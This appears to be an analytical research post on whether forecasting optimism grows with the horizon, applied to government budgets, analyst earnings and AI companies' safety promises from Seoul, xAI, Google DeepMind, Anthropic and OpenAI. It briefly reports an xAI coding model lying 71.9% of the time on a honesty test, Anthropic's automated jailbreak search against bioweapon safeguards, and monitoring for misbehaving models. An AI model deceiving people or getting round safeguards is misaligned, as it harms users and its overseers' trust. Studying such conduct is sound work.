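Economists have the clearest evidence that optimism grows with the horizon, although it concerns amounts of money, not dates. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead, and economic growth by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same horizons.

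When the horizon tripled from one year to three, the growth bias became 4.5 times as large and the budget bias more than seven times as large. Slip ratios can't be calculated for errors in money, but a bias that grows faster than the horizon is the nearest equivalent of the strong form. Frankel points out that forecast errors would be larger at longer horizons even if governments forecast as well as possible. But a good forecaster's errors would be balanced between optimism and pessimism, and these leaned towards optimism. Frankel's explanation is that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking.

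Countries varied widely around these averages. At three years, the American and British governments were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP, which was about the size of their actual deficits, so they were repeatedly predicting that the deficit would disappear. South Africa, Canada and New Zealand were too pessimistic about their budgets, and Chile underestimated its growth by 0.8 points at one year. Frankel's regressions of budget errors on growth errors also cover 33 countries at one year but only 28 at three, with fewer than half as many observations. Some of the steep rise could therefore come from differences in which governments publish long forecasts. Frankel also notes that some officials may knowingly set an ambitious target, in which case the error is partly a measure of how far the result fell short of a goal.

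Company earnings allow a closer comparison, because analysts forecast the same figure many times before it is announced. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, studied forecasts for American companies made between 1984 and 2001. In all five periods they examined, the median forecast of earnings per share was too high about a year ahead, and analysts lowered their forecasts as the announcement approached. They quote a 1998 *Business Week* article that put early estimates for large American companies 5% to 8% above actual earnings.

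In the 1980s, analysts' forecasts became less optimistic as the announcement approached but did not become pessimistic. From 1992 they turned pessimistic two months before the announcement, and from 1995 they did so three months before. By the last month, the median forecast was about one cent per share too low. Better information can explain why errors shrink, but not why analysts so regularly started too high and finished too low. A fixed or proportional error cannot explain this either, because neither would change sign. The forecasts of the 1990s therefore resemble a ratio that rises with the horizon, from slightly below 1 to above it. For the 1980s, the steady decline in optimism establishes only the weak form.

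### Why the horizon might matter

Buehler and colleagues attribute the planning fallacy to what people think about when they predict. They asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for the work, 3% were about possible problems and 7% were about past projects. In another study, the optimism disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the prediction. People who predicted when someone else would finish drew more on that person's past and overestimated the time.

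Under this explanation, the ratio of actual to forecast time need not rise with the length of the plan. If interruptions take up a third of every week and the plan ignores them, a three-week plan and a three-year plan will both take 1.5 times as long as forecast. The ratio would rise only if people also left more out of distant plans. Some of the evidence fits the explanation poorly, since students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past than those who finished late.

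Abstract thinking could change the ratio in either direction. Forgetting difficulties would make distant forecasts more optimistic, and Kanten's shrinking hours would make them less so. Kanten acknowledges that construal level theory is so general that it can often support opposite predictions. The theory is therefore a weak reason to expect either pattern before seeing data.

People may also fail to think of all the steps in a task. If they always miss a third of the work, the delay is proportional to the length of the task. If they miss a quarter of it in near plans and half in distant ones, the ratio of actual to estimated time rises from 1.33 to 2. Researchers have found that people give longer estimates when they list the steps first. In *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, Moher found across five studies that this lengthened estimates less for distant tasks than for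 near ones, because people thought of the distant steps abstractly. This suggests that listing the steps, a common remedy, works less well for distant plans, though it doesn't prove that those plans omit more.

Steps that must be done in order cause a different problem. Suppose each step has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking three, and the planner allows one month per step because that is the most likely time. A project with one step will probably finish on time. A project with 24 steps will take about 43 months on average, 1.8 times the forecast, because the slow steps add up and no step is ever faster than planned. But the typical ratio of actual to forecast time is already about 1.7 with three steps, and it rises little after that. A chain of steps alone would therefore do little to make four-year forecasts worse than one-year ones.

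The ratio keeps rising for longer if distant projects involve more people. With the same odds, a stage that has to wait for four independent teams will take 2.7 months on average instead of 1.8, because one slow team delays the whole stage. Larger teams also spend more time on coordination. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment with Lego in which teams of four needed about 50% more total working time than teams of two. Doubling the team therefore cut the building time by only a quarter, rather than the half a naive planner would expect.

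Forecasters may also benefit from being too optimistic. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* assumes that people enjoy believing a task will be easy and accept some bad planning in return. The paper cites experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced their optimism, while paying them to finish quickly increased it. If an optimistic forecast brings benefits immediately and embarrassment only when the date arrives, distant forecasts should be the most optimistic. In 2001, the White House predicted budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which Frankel says helped persuade Congress to approve tax cuts and spending increases. The outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size.

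Close to the date, the same self-interest can make people cautious. Richardson and colleagues argue that managers guide analysts towards a figure the company can beat, because investors reward companies for beating it. The last forecasts had a 66% chance of being too low in companies whose insiders sold shares after the announcement, against 54% in other companies. This is a correlation, and the explanation might be that insiders sell after unexpectedly good news. But forecasts also changed from optimistic to pessimistic more often in companies whose insiders sold (27% against 21%). Analysts seem to benefit too, since Ke and Yu (2006) found that those who moved from optimistic to pessimistic forecasts were less likely to lose their jobs. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) also examined the reverse, in which managers guide forecasts upwards so that the company will miss them.

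Whether a budget rule makes forecasts more honest depends on who makes the forecasts. Frankel found that euro-area governments, which had to keep their deficits within limits, made even more optimistic forecasts than other countries did. He concludes that political leaders met their targets by changing the forecast instead of the policy. Canada, which wanted to avoid missing its balanced-budget target, overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004. Chile set up institutions in 2000 that protected its forecasts from political pressure, and its growth and budget forecasts were not too optimistic even in boom years.

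## Have AI companies kept safety promises due within about a year?

In 2024 and early 2025, AI companies made at least three safety promises with a specific result and a deadline less than a year away. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will identify and handle severe risks from its models. Elon Musk's company xAI then set its own deadline for finishing its framework, and Google DeepMind set a target date for putting its framework into practice. Anthropic alone later set many more short-term goals in its roadmap.

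| Promise | Made | Due | Met | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul framework: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | 21 May 2024 | 10 Feb 2025 | By March 2025 | 7 weeks at most | 1.2 at most |
| Seoul framework: IBM, Samsung | 21 May 2024 | 10 Feb 2025 | Narrower documents by March 2025 | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading |
| Seoul framework: xAI | 21 May 2024 | 10 Feb 2025 | 20 Aug 2025 | 191 days | 1.7 |
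| Seoul framework: Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | 21 May 2024 | 10 Feb 2025 | Not by Dec 2025 | Over 9 months | Over 2.1 |
| Seoul framework: Mistral AI, Zhipu AI | 21 May 2024 | 10 Feb 2025 | Not by June 2026 | Over 15 months | Over 2.8 |
| xAI's own deadline for a final framework | 10 Feb 2025 | 10 May 2025 | 20 Aug 2025 | 102 days | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind's framework in operation | 17 May 2024 | Early 2025 | 4 Feb 2025, by its own account | None | About 1 |

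### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul promise on 21 May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what the company would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts the deadline at 10 February 2025, a horizon of 265 days.

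Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already published frameworks when they signed, so only 13 of the 16 companies still had to write one. A few weeks after the deadline, six of the 13 had a final framework and xAI had a draft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, but METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, does not count either as a full framework. IBM's document summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's dealt with AI that runs on devices.

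The other four had published nothing, and the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still included no framework from them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies on safety, covers the period to 3 June 2026. It lists a full published framework among the things that two of the four, Mistral and Zhipu (a Chinese company now called Z.ai), still needed to produce. In November 2025 Future of Life Institute (2025) had recorded Zhipu's framework as published, but this conflicts with METR's count and the institute's later review.

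Four more companies joined after Seoul, so they had less time and are hard to compare with the original 16. The UK government added new signatories to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but 01.AI and Minimax had not by December 2025.

The typical delay depends on whether two borderline documents, IBM's and Samsung's, count. If they don't, six of the 13 companies finished on time or within weeks of the deadline, and the median slip ratio is 1.7, because xAI took 70% longer than promised. If they do, eight of the 13 finished that promptly, and the median is at most 1.2.

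The four companies that never published are better evidence about priorities than about forecasting, because they probably did not misjudge how long the work would take. Cohere and G42, which are far smaller than Google or Amazon, wrote frameworks in the time available. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently played down severe risks from advanced AI, and that Zhipu deferred to government guidance instead of developing its own strategy. Missing the deadline also had few consequences. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that France had refocused the summit on innovation and economic opportunity, and that the sessions on company frameworks took place in hotels away from the main event.

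### xAI's two deadlines

xAI missed two deadlines for the same document. It had a draft ready for the Paris summit, with 10 February 2025 in the file name, in which xAI (2025) planned to release an updated version "within three months". A second copy that xAI posted has 20 February in its file name, which would move the due date from 10 May to 20 May. In mid-May Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the company had missed the earlier date, citing The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises. The final *Risk Management Framework* from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August. Whichever draft one counts from, xAI took slightly more than twice as long as it had planned.

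The two deadlines allow a small test of whether optimism grows with the horizon, because both were for the same milestone. xAI missed the Seoul deadline, set 265 days ahead, by 191 days, and the second deadline, set 89 days ahead, by 102 days. The longer forecast was off by more days but by a smaller proportion of its horizon, with a slip ratio of 1.7 against 2.1. This fits the weak form of horizon-dependent optimism but not the strong form. However, the comparison rests on a single document, and xAI shared the first date with 15 other companies but chose the second itself.

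The draft suggests why the work took longer than three months. Most of its thresholds were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of virology knowledge, and xAI wrote that its plans for evaluating and preventing loss of control were "not yet fully developed", so it still had technical decisions to make as well as a text to finish. xAI kept releasing models in the meantime. In July 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) described the launch of its new flagship. xAI had limited the draft to future models "not currently in development", so it could release others before the framework applied.

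### Google DeepMind's aim

Google DeepMind promised a working practice, which is harder to deliver than a document and harder for outsiders to check. Dragan, King and Dafoe wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (17 May 2024) that the company aimed to have its framework "fully implemented by early 2025". It would have to build tests that give early warning of dangerous capabilities, run them often enough to catch a model before it crossed a threshold, and apply protections when a test gave a warning. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that this meant testing each time the computing power used to train a model grew sixfold, or after three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

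Google DeepMind announced in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (4 February 2025) that it had implemented the framework in its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. That was 263 days after it stated the aim, and most readers would accept early February as "early 2025". But the company did not say it had "fully" implemented the framework, and it mentioned evaluation, which is only part of what the framework covers. Nine months later the Future of Life Institute still described the extent of implementation as unclear.

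The aim was also modest. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* points out that the 2024 document often uses "aim" but never "commit", and that it did not tie specific protections to specific test results. A company can implement such a framework without changing much. Google DeepMind also replaced the first version on the day it reported implementing it, and lists two further versions, from September 2025 and April 2026. An outsider checking for full implementation would have had seven to nine months before the text changed.

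I would count this promise as met on time, with low confidence.

### Punctual documents can be thin

The Seoul text lists what a framework should contain, so it is easy to check whether companies met the deadline by publishing less than they had promised. METR's March 2025 comparison records which frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Of the nine final frameworks from original signatories, six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon's lacked conditions for halting development, Naver's had only conditions for halting deployment, and Cohere's had none of the three. By this stricter test, only three of the 13 companies that still had a framework to write had delivered what they promised by March 2025.

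Other reviewers were harsher. In a press release nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the 16 signatories, including Meta, had failed to meet at least one part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks published by the end of that year. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54%. The wording was often too vague to establish whether a company had kept its commitments.

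xAI's final safety framework was not thorough, despite the extra time. The draft had given example thresholds for six public tests of biological and cyber capabilities, and the final version dropped all six. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes the loss of the draft's thresholds as the biggest change, which is slightly too strong because the final version contains two thresholds. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. AI Lab Watch also doubted xAI's statement that its security could stop a motivated thief without state backing, because a week later Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code base.

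Companies can reply that the Seoul text allowed for their approaches to evolve with the science, as long as they explained the changes publicly. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped the most demanding part, their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and that some made a pause depend on what competitors did. But companies also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model with uncontrollable risks, so explaining the change does not settle whether they kept that promise.

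### Publishing a document and changing a practice

Google DeepMind's aim is the only one of these dated promises that concerns a practice, so we can't tell from the deadlines alone whether companies are more punctual in publishing documents than in changing their practices. The commitments that 16 companies made to the White House allow a larger comparison, but only of how fully companies kept their promises. The White House announced that the companies would undertake these commitments "immediately" but gave no completion dates, so delays can't be measured.

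Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 indicators directly from the commitments. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, with a quotation to support each score. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Apple had signed only five months before the evidence cutoff, but the time since signing does not explain much of the variation among the other companies. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act.

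The worst-kept commitment was to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give its average score as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the company scores they report, in which eleven companies scored zero and three shared the top score of 66.7%. The commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws had the next-lowest average, 34.4%, with eight companies scoring zero. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for that result, because a bounty only works if people know about it.

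Companies were generally better at keeping promises to publish information. All 16 had reported what their models could do, and 15 had described uses the models were unsuitable for. But only two had shown that they gave their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority, only two had shared safety information with the government, and only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

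Part of this gap arises because the researchers counted only public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their conduct. One practice, marking AI-generated images and audio, is an exception. The eight companies that make such models averaged 84% on it, higher than on any other commitment. Many of them followed a shared industry standard, which may have made the work easier to define and finish.

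A company can also publish a safety framework and then fail to follow it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 review, Anthropic and xAI reported that most of their frameworks were in operation, while OpenAI was still implementing its own. xAI's answer is hard to accept. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model a week after publishing its final framework, and the model lied 71.9% of the time on MASK, well above the framework's limit of 50%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, thinks the risk of losing control is arguably greater with such models, because they can act on their own.

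Gallagher describes two similar disputes from February 2026. OpenAI released a model it had rated "High" for cyber capability without all the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that critics believed its framework required. The company replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Google released a much more capable version of its Deep Think system without publishing a new risk evaluation. A spokesperson first said that the tests of an earlier model still applied, then added that Google had run more tests before the launch. In all three disputes, the company itself decided what its published framework required.

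## How has Anthropic done on the dated goals in its safety roadmap?

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The roadmap covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the goals should be "ambitious but achievable" and lets Anthropic revise them, but requires it to disclose in its regular Risk Reports which goals it changed or failed to meet.

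On 19 February Anthropic set eight goals, the nearest due in six weeks and the furthest in more than sixteen months. An ideal test would have one forecaster date many milestones on a single day, and this comes close. The company added three more goals in April and two in October. By 19 October it had closed eight of the thirteen.

### The eight closed goals

The dates and outcomes below come from Anthropic's archive of former goals. For goals listed there only as complete "by" or "as of" a date, the slip ratio is an upper limit.

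| Goal | Set (2026) | Due | Outcome | Days allowed | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 19 Feb | 1 Apr | Done 29 Mar | 41 | 0.93 |
| Choose and begin one to three security "moonshots" | 19 Feb | 1 Apr | Done by 2 Apr | 41 | 1.02 at most |
| Set a new data retention goal, or announce that there will be none | 2 Apr | 11 May | Announced on 5 May that there would be none | 39 | 0.85 |
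| Moonshot: inventory of what extreme security would need | 2 Apr | 15 May, moved to 30 Sep | "Broadly achieved" by 30 Sep | 43 | 4.2 |
| Policy roadmap | 19 Feb | 1 Jul | Done by 8 Jul | 132 | 1.05 at most |
| Moonshot: prototype for tracing outputs to a particular model | 2 Apr | 30 Sep | Done 30 Sep | 181 | 1.0 |
| Upholding Claude's constitution | 19 Feb | 1 Oct | Retired 19 Oct, partly done | 224 | Over 1.08 if unmet |
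| Automated search for jailbreaks | 19 Feb | 1 Jan 2027 | Done 6 Oct | 316 | 0.72 |

Anthropic met six of the eight goals early or within about a week of the original date, and the median slip ratio (actual time divided by planned time) is 1.0. By comparison, xAI took about twice as long as planned to finish its safety framework.

Some of these goals were easy to meet. Anthropic could meet the second data retention goal just by announcing that there would be no new goal. It probably met the policy goal on time with its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which is dated June. But in February Anthropic had described rules that would become stricter as AI capabilities increased, perhaps ending in something like the regulation of nuclear energy. The framework sets out what governments should do in the near term, so it may leave out the stricter rules.

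The jailbreak goal is the best evidence that Anthropic can predict when it will get a research result. The company built an automated system to attack its biological weapons safeguards and compared it with the outsiders it had paid to attack them between April and September. The comparison covered eight questions that the safeguards should stop a model from answering, each tested against three generations of the safeguards, for a total of 24 cases. The system beat the best human submission in 23 cases and tied in one. It needed one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

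That is a strong result on the test Anthropic had set in advance, but the comparison Anthropic described covered only biological weapons, while the goal also mentioned chemical ones. Anthropic also announced the result in a short update, with a fuller account to follow, so outsiders could not yet examine the attacks.

### The date that moved

The inventory was part of a project to find out how Anthropic could work under extreme security, for example on networks cut off from the internet. On 5 May, with ten days left, the company postponed the deadline by four and a half months. It said it wanted to use the people and resources for a broader programme of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety.

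Anthropic had warned in April that it might give the project lower priority, but only after the inventory was finished. The decision may well have been right, but it still counts as a delay, because competing work is a common reason projects run late and a planner who ignores it will set dates that are too early. Anthropic's own rule is that it will try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it cannot carry them out, which leaves it free to do so when its priorities change.

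The slip ratio of 4.2 probably makes the project look worse than it was. By the autumn Anthropic had gone beyond an inventory and built prototype environments to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. In February it had said that each moonshot should answer its main questions within six months, and this one roughly did. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon.

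Anthropic's roadmap of 5 May listed the new deadline as 15 September in one place and 30 September in another. In July the company corrected the 15 September date, calling it a typing error. The explanation is believable because the note announcing the postponement gave 30 September from the start.

### Goals that changed along the way

Anthropic changed the requirements of three of the closed goals. In the extreme security project, it put little work into physical security, though the plan had included it. In the other moonshot, it aimed to develop "provable inference", a way of proving that an output came from a particular set of model weights, so that nobody could secretly alter or replace the model. It built a working prototype but renamed the project "inference verification", saying the old name suggested a narrower approach than it needed. The change may make technical sense, but a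 system can verify outputs without proving where they came from.

The constitution goal changed most. Originally, the goal was to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July, Anthropic reworded it so that the 90 days start when the company deploys a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new wording allows more time whenever deployment comes after the internal update.

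Anthropic retired the whole goal eighteen days after the October deadline. It had kept the constitution public and current, and its assessments of Claude's behaviour now routinely used interpretability. It had also tested those assessments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, though less extensively than planned. It had checked a sample of its training data against the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic had been highly confident about the part of the goal that included the testing and only moderately confident about the interpretability work, but the interpretability work seems to have gone better.

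After Anthropic retired the goal, the roadmap had no dated goal for alignment. Anthropic wrote that it was still considering which goals would help most, and kept only the promise to update the constitution within 90 days. Alignment is arguably the hardest of the four areas to schedule, so leaving it out will make Anthropic's future scores on the roadmap look better than if it had set a new date.

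### How the score depends on the counting

The share of goals met depends on how one treats the postponed, retired and redefined ones. These counts allow a week's leeway.

| Way of counting | Goals met |
|---|---|
| Latest dates, leaving out the retired goal | 7 of 7 |
| Latest dates, with the retired goal as a miss | 7 of 8 |
| Original dates, with the retired goal as a miss | 6 of 8 |
| Original dates, with retired and redefined goals as misses | 5 of 8 |

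The third count seems the fairest, because the original date is the forecast being tested and Anthropic admits that it did not do everything it intended for the constitution. Also counting the prototype as a miss seems harsh, because it does most of what the company described in April.

On that count, optimism does not grow with the horizon. Four of the goals allowed less than 50 days and four allowed more than 130, and Anthropic missed one in each group. A regression on the seven completed goals gives a slope β of about 0.75. A slope above 1 would mean that the slip ratio rises with the horizon. But the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 1.5, and the postponed inventory accounts for most of the apparent fall in the slip ratio at longer horizons. Using the inventory's revised date instead gives a β of about 0.96. Eight goals from one company in one year are too few to settle whether optimism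 grows with the horizon.

The evidence on long-range goals is also incomplete in a way that favours Anthropic. In February the company set three goals with a deadline of 1 January 2027. It finished one of them, the jailbreak search, early, and this already counts as a success, but the other two cannot count as late until the deadline passes.

### Goals still open

Anthropic's roadmap listed five unfinished goals on 19 October.

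| Goal | Set | Due | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal on independent evaluators inside AI companies | 19 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 57 |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why there is none | 19 Oct 2026 | 15 Jan 2027 | 88 |
| Fully automated investigation of attacks | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 316 |
| "Eyes on everything" | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 316 |
| "Leveling up across the board" in security | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jul 2027 | 497 |

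The two policy goals require only documents, and Anthropic can meet the second by explaining why it decided against a proposal. A proposal now seems likely, because *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) already sets out principles for legislation on the subject.

The other three goals will be better evidence about long-range forecasting. The automated investigator is meant to look for patterns of misuse across many users with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products. "Eyes on everything" means keeping central records of all critical AI development inside the company and using AI to search them for security threats or worrying behaviour by staff or models.

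The broad security goal has the longest horizon and the loosest test, which is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. In October Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to this goal without moving the deadline, so not every change to the roadmap has made a goal easier.

### Capabilities may arrive before the safeguards

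Anthropic had expected to finish most of its February goals before AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, perhaps in early 2027. On 10 November 2026 the company told investors that it had met its threshold for this (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The relevant part of the threshold is that AI capabilities advance as much in one year as they otherwise would in two, with AI itself plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain.

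Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold even earlier, by 15 July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed it.

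The work that Anthropic's roadmap expected to be finished by this stage included six named pieces. By 19 October, Anthropic had completed three (the moonshots, the jailbreak search and the policy roadmap) and part of a fourth (the measures for upholding the constitution). It had not finished the automated investigator or the monitoring of its own AI development. The monitoring matters most here because it is meant to catch problems in the kind of work that AI is speeding up. If any forecast was wrong, it was the one about capabilities.

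### Do public goals work as a forcing function?

Anthropic's main argument for publishing the goals is that they act as a "forcing function". Many of them require several departments to work together, sometimes against the company's immediate commercial interests, and a public date makes the work harder to put off. Anthropic cites earlier versions of the policy, which required stronger safeguards before it could release models able to help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons. The company put those safeguards into use in May 2025.

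That example is evidence that a stronger kind of pressure works than the one the roadmap applies. Under the old policy, failing to build the safeguards would have delayed a product, whereas missing a roadmap goal causes the company only some embarrassment. Anthropic also chose not to set a public deadline for a major data retention project it was starting in May. It decided that a deadline would not help because other internal processes would apply enough pressure.

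Anthropic met most of its original dates, one almost three months early, so the dates look more like careful forecasts with some slack than deadlines set to push people. This record doesn't show that the dates made anyone work faster.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of the new policy, describes the roadmap as mostly very high level, with some good details. Vague goals are easier to meet, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has met them. Outsiders can read the policy framework and the constitution, but they have to rely on Anthropic's own account of the data retention report, the security inventory and the prototype.

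Employees are better placed to object, because all full-time staff can see the unredacted roadmap. The February policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its procedures. A fuller check might reveal more. When METR reviewed the Risk Report with access to private data, it thought the public version understated how much AI progress had sped up, Zinner writes. Nobody outside the company has examined the closed roadmap goals this way.

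### The conditional promises before the roadmap

The roadmap partly replaced Anthropic's older conditional promises. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this system implied that Anthropic would temporarily pause training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The second version made this explicit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeats the commitment.

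Anthropic described the safeguards for the nearer levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. It named some capabilities that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, such as substantially helping a state's weapons programme or dramatically speeding up AI development. Once a model could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, the company would also have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

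Anthropic kept its promise for the level it had defined, ASL-3, by introducing that level's safeguards in May 2025. The same month, it eased the ASL-3 security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. The company argued that the relevant dangers did not depend much on such insiders stealing a model.

Anthropic did worse on its promises about the next level. It had promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, two months before it needed the ASL-3 safeguards, saying that capabilities do not fall neatly into levels.

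In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a routine round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the limit to six months, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed tests.

These promises have no slip ratios, but Anthropic delivered the safeguards it had planned in detail and withdrew commitments for the higher, more distant levels as it approached them. This resembles greater optimism at longer horizons, although the higher levels were also much more demanding.

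### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not use stolen models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require the fourth level on a security scale developed by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic's own plans include the moonshots, the internal monitoring, the jailbreak search and systematic assessments of alignment. These steps are useful, but Anthropic can complete them all without reaching the security it recommends for the industry.

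Anthropic goes further than Karnofsky's point that rivals would not stop. Its central reason is that the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

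Anthropic adds that it had expected its capability thresholds to give clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which they passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge but nobody could show that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory studies did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it reached the higher levels, and they were not. The old policy therefore rested partly on an optimistic forecast about politics, which Anthropic could not make come true through engineering.

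The timing fits a less generous reading, that Anthropic relaxed its rules because they were about to become burdensome. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating junior research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, and published a report on the model's risks anyway. But a sincere developer would also discover around this point that the rules could not work.

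Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a release is safe, but it also decides what counts as a good argument. Others felt misled about the old policy. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the change, recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky writes in the post that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments, but he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the policy was more binding.

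Both accounts can be true, because the text permitted the change and people who relied on what employees told them still had good reason to expect the company to pause. Predictions of a developer's behaviour based on such a promise should allow for the chance that the developer will rewrite it.

Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first, but in August he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was disclosing a good deal of alarming information that it could have withheld.

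Anthropic has also held back a model when no rule required it. On 30 November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to the release of its latest frontier model while it strengthened safeguards against hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay applies to general release (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), whereas the old commitment also covered training.

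## What became of OpenAI's four-year plan to solve superintelligence alignment?

OpenAI announced its Superalignment project on 5 July 2023, so the four years end in July 2027. No goal in Anthropic's roadmap is set as much as two years ahead. OpenAI closed the project's team ten months after the announcement.

### The planned route

OpenAI wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could arrive within the decade, and that the company had no way to control such a system. OpenAI planned to first build an "automated alignment researcher", an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence.

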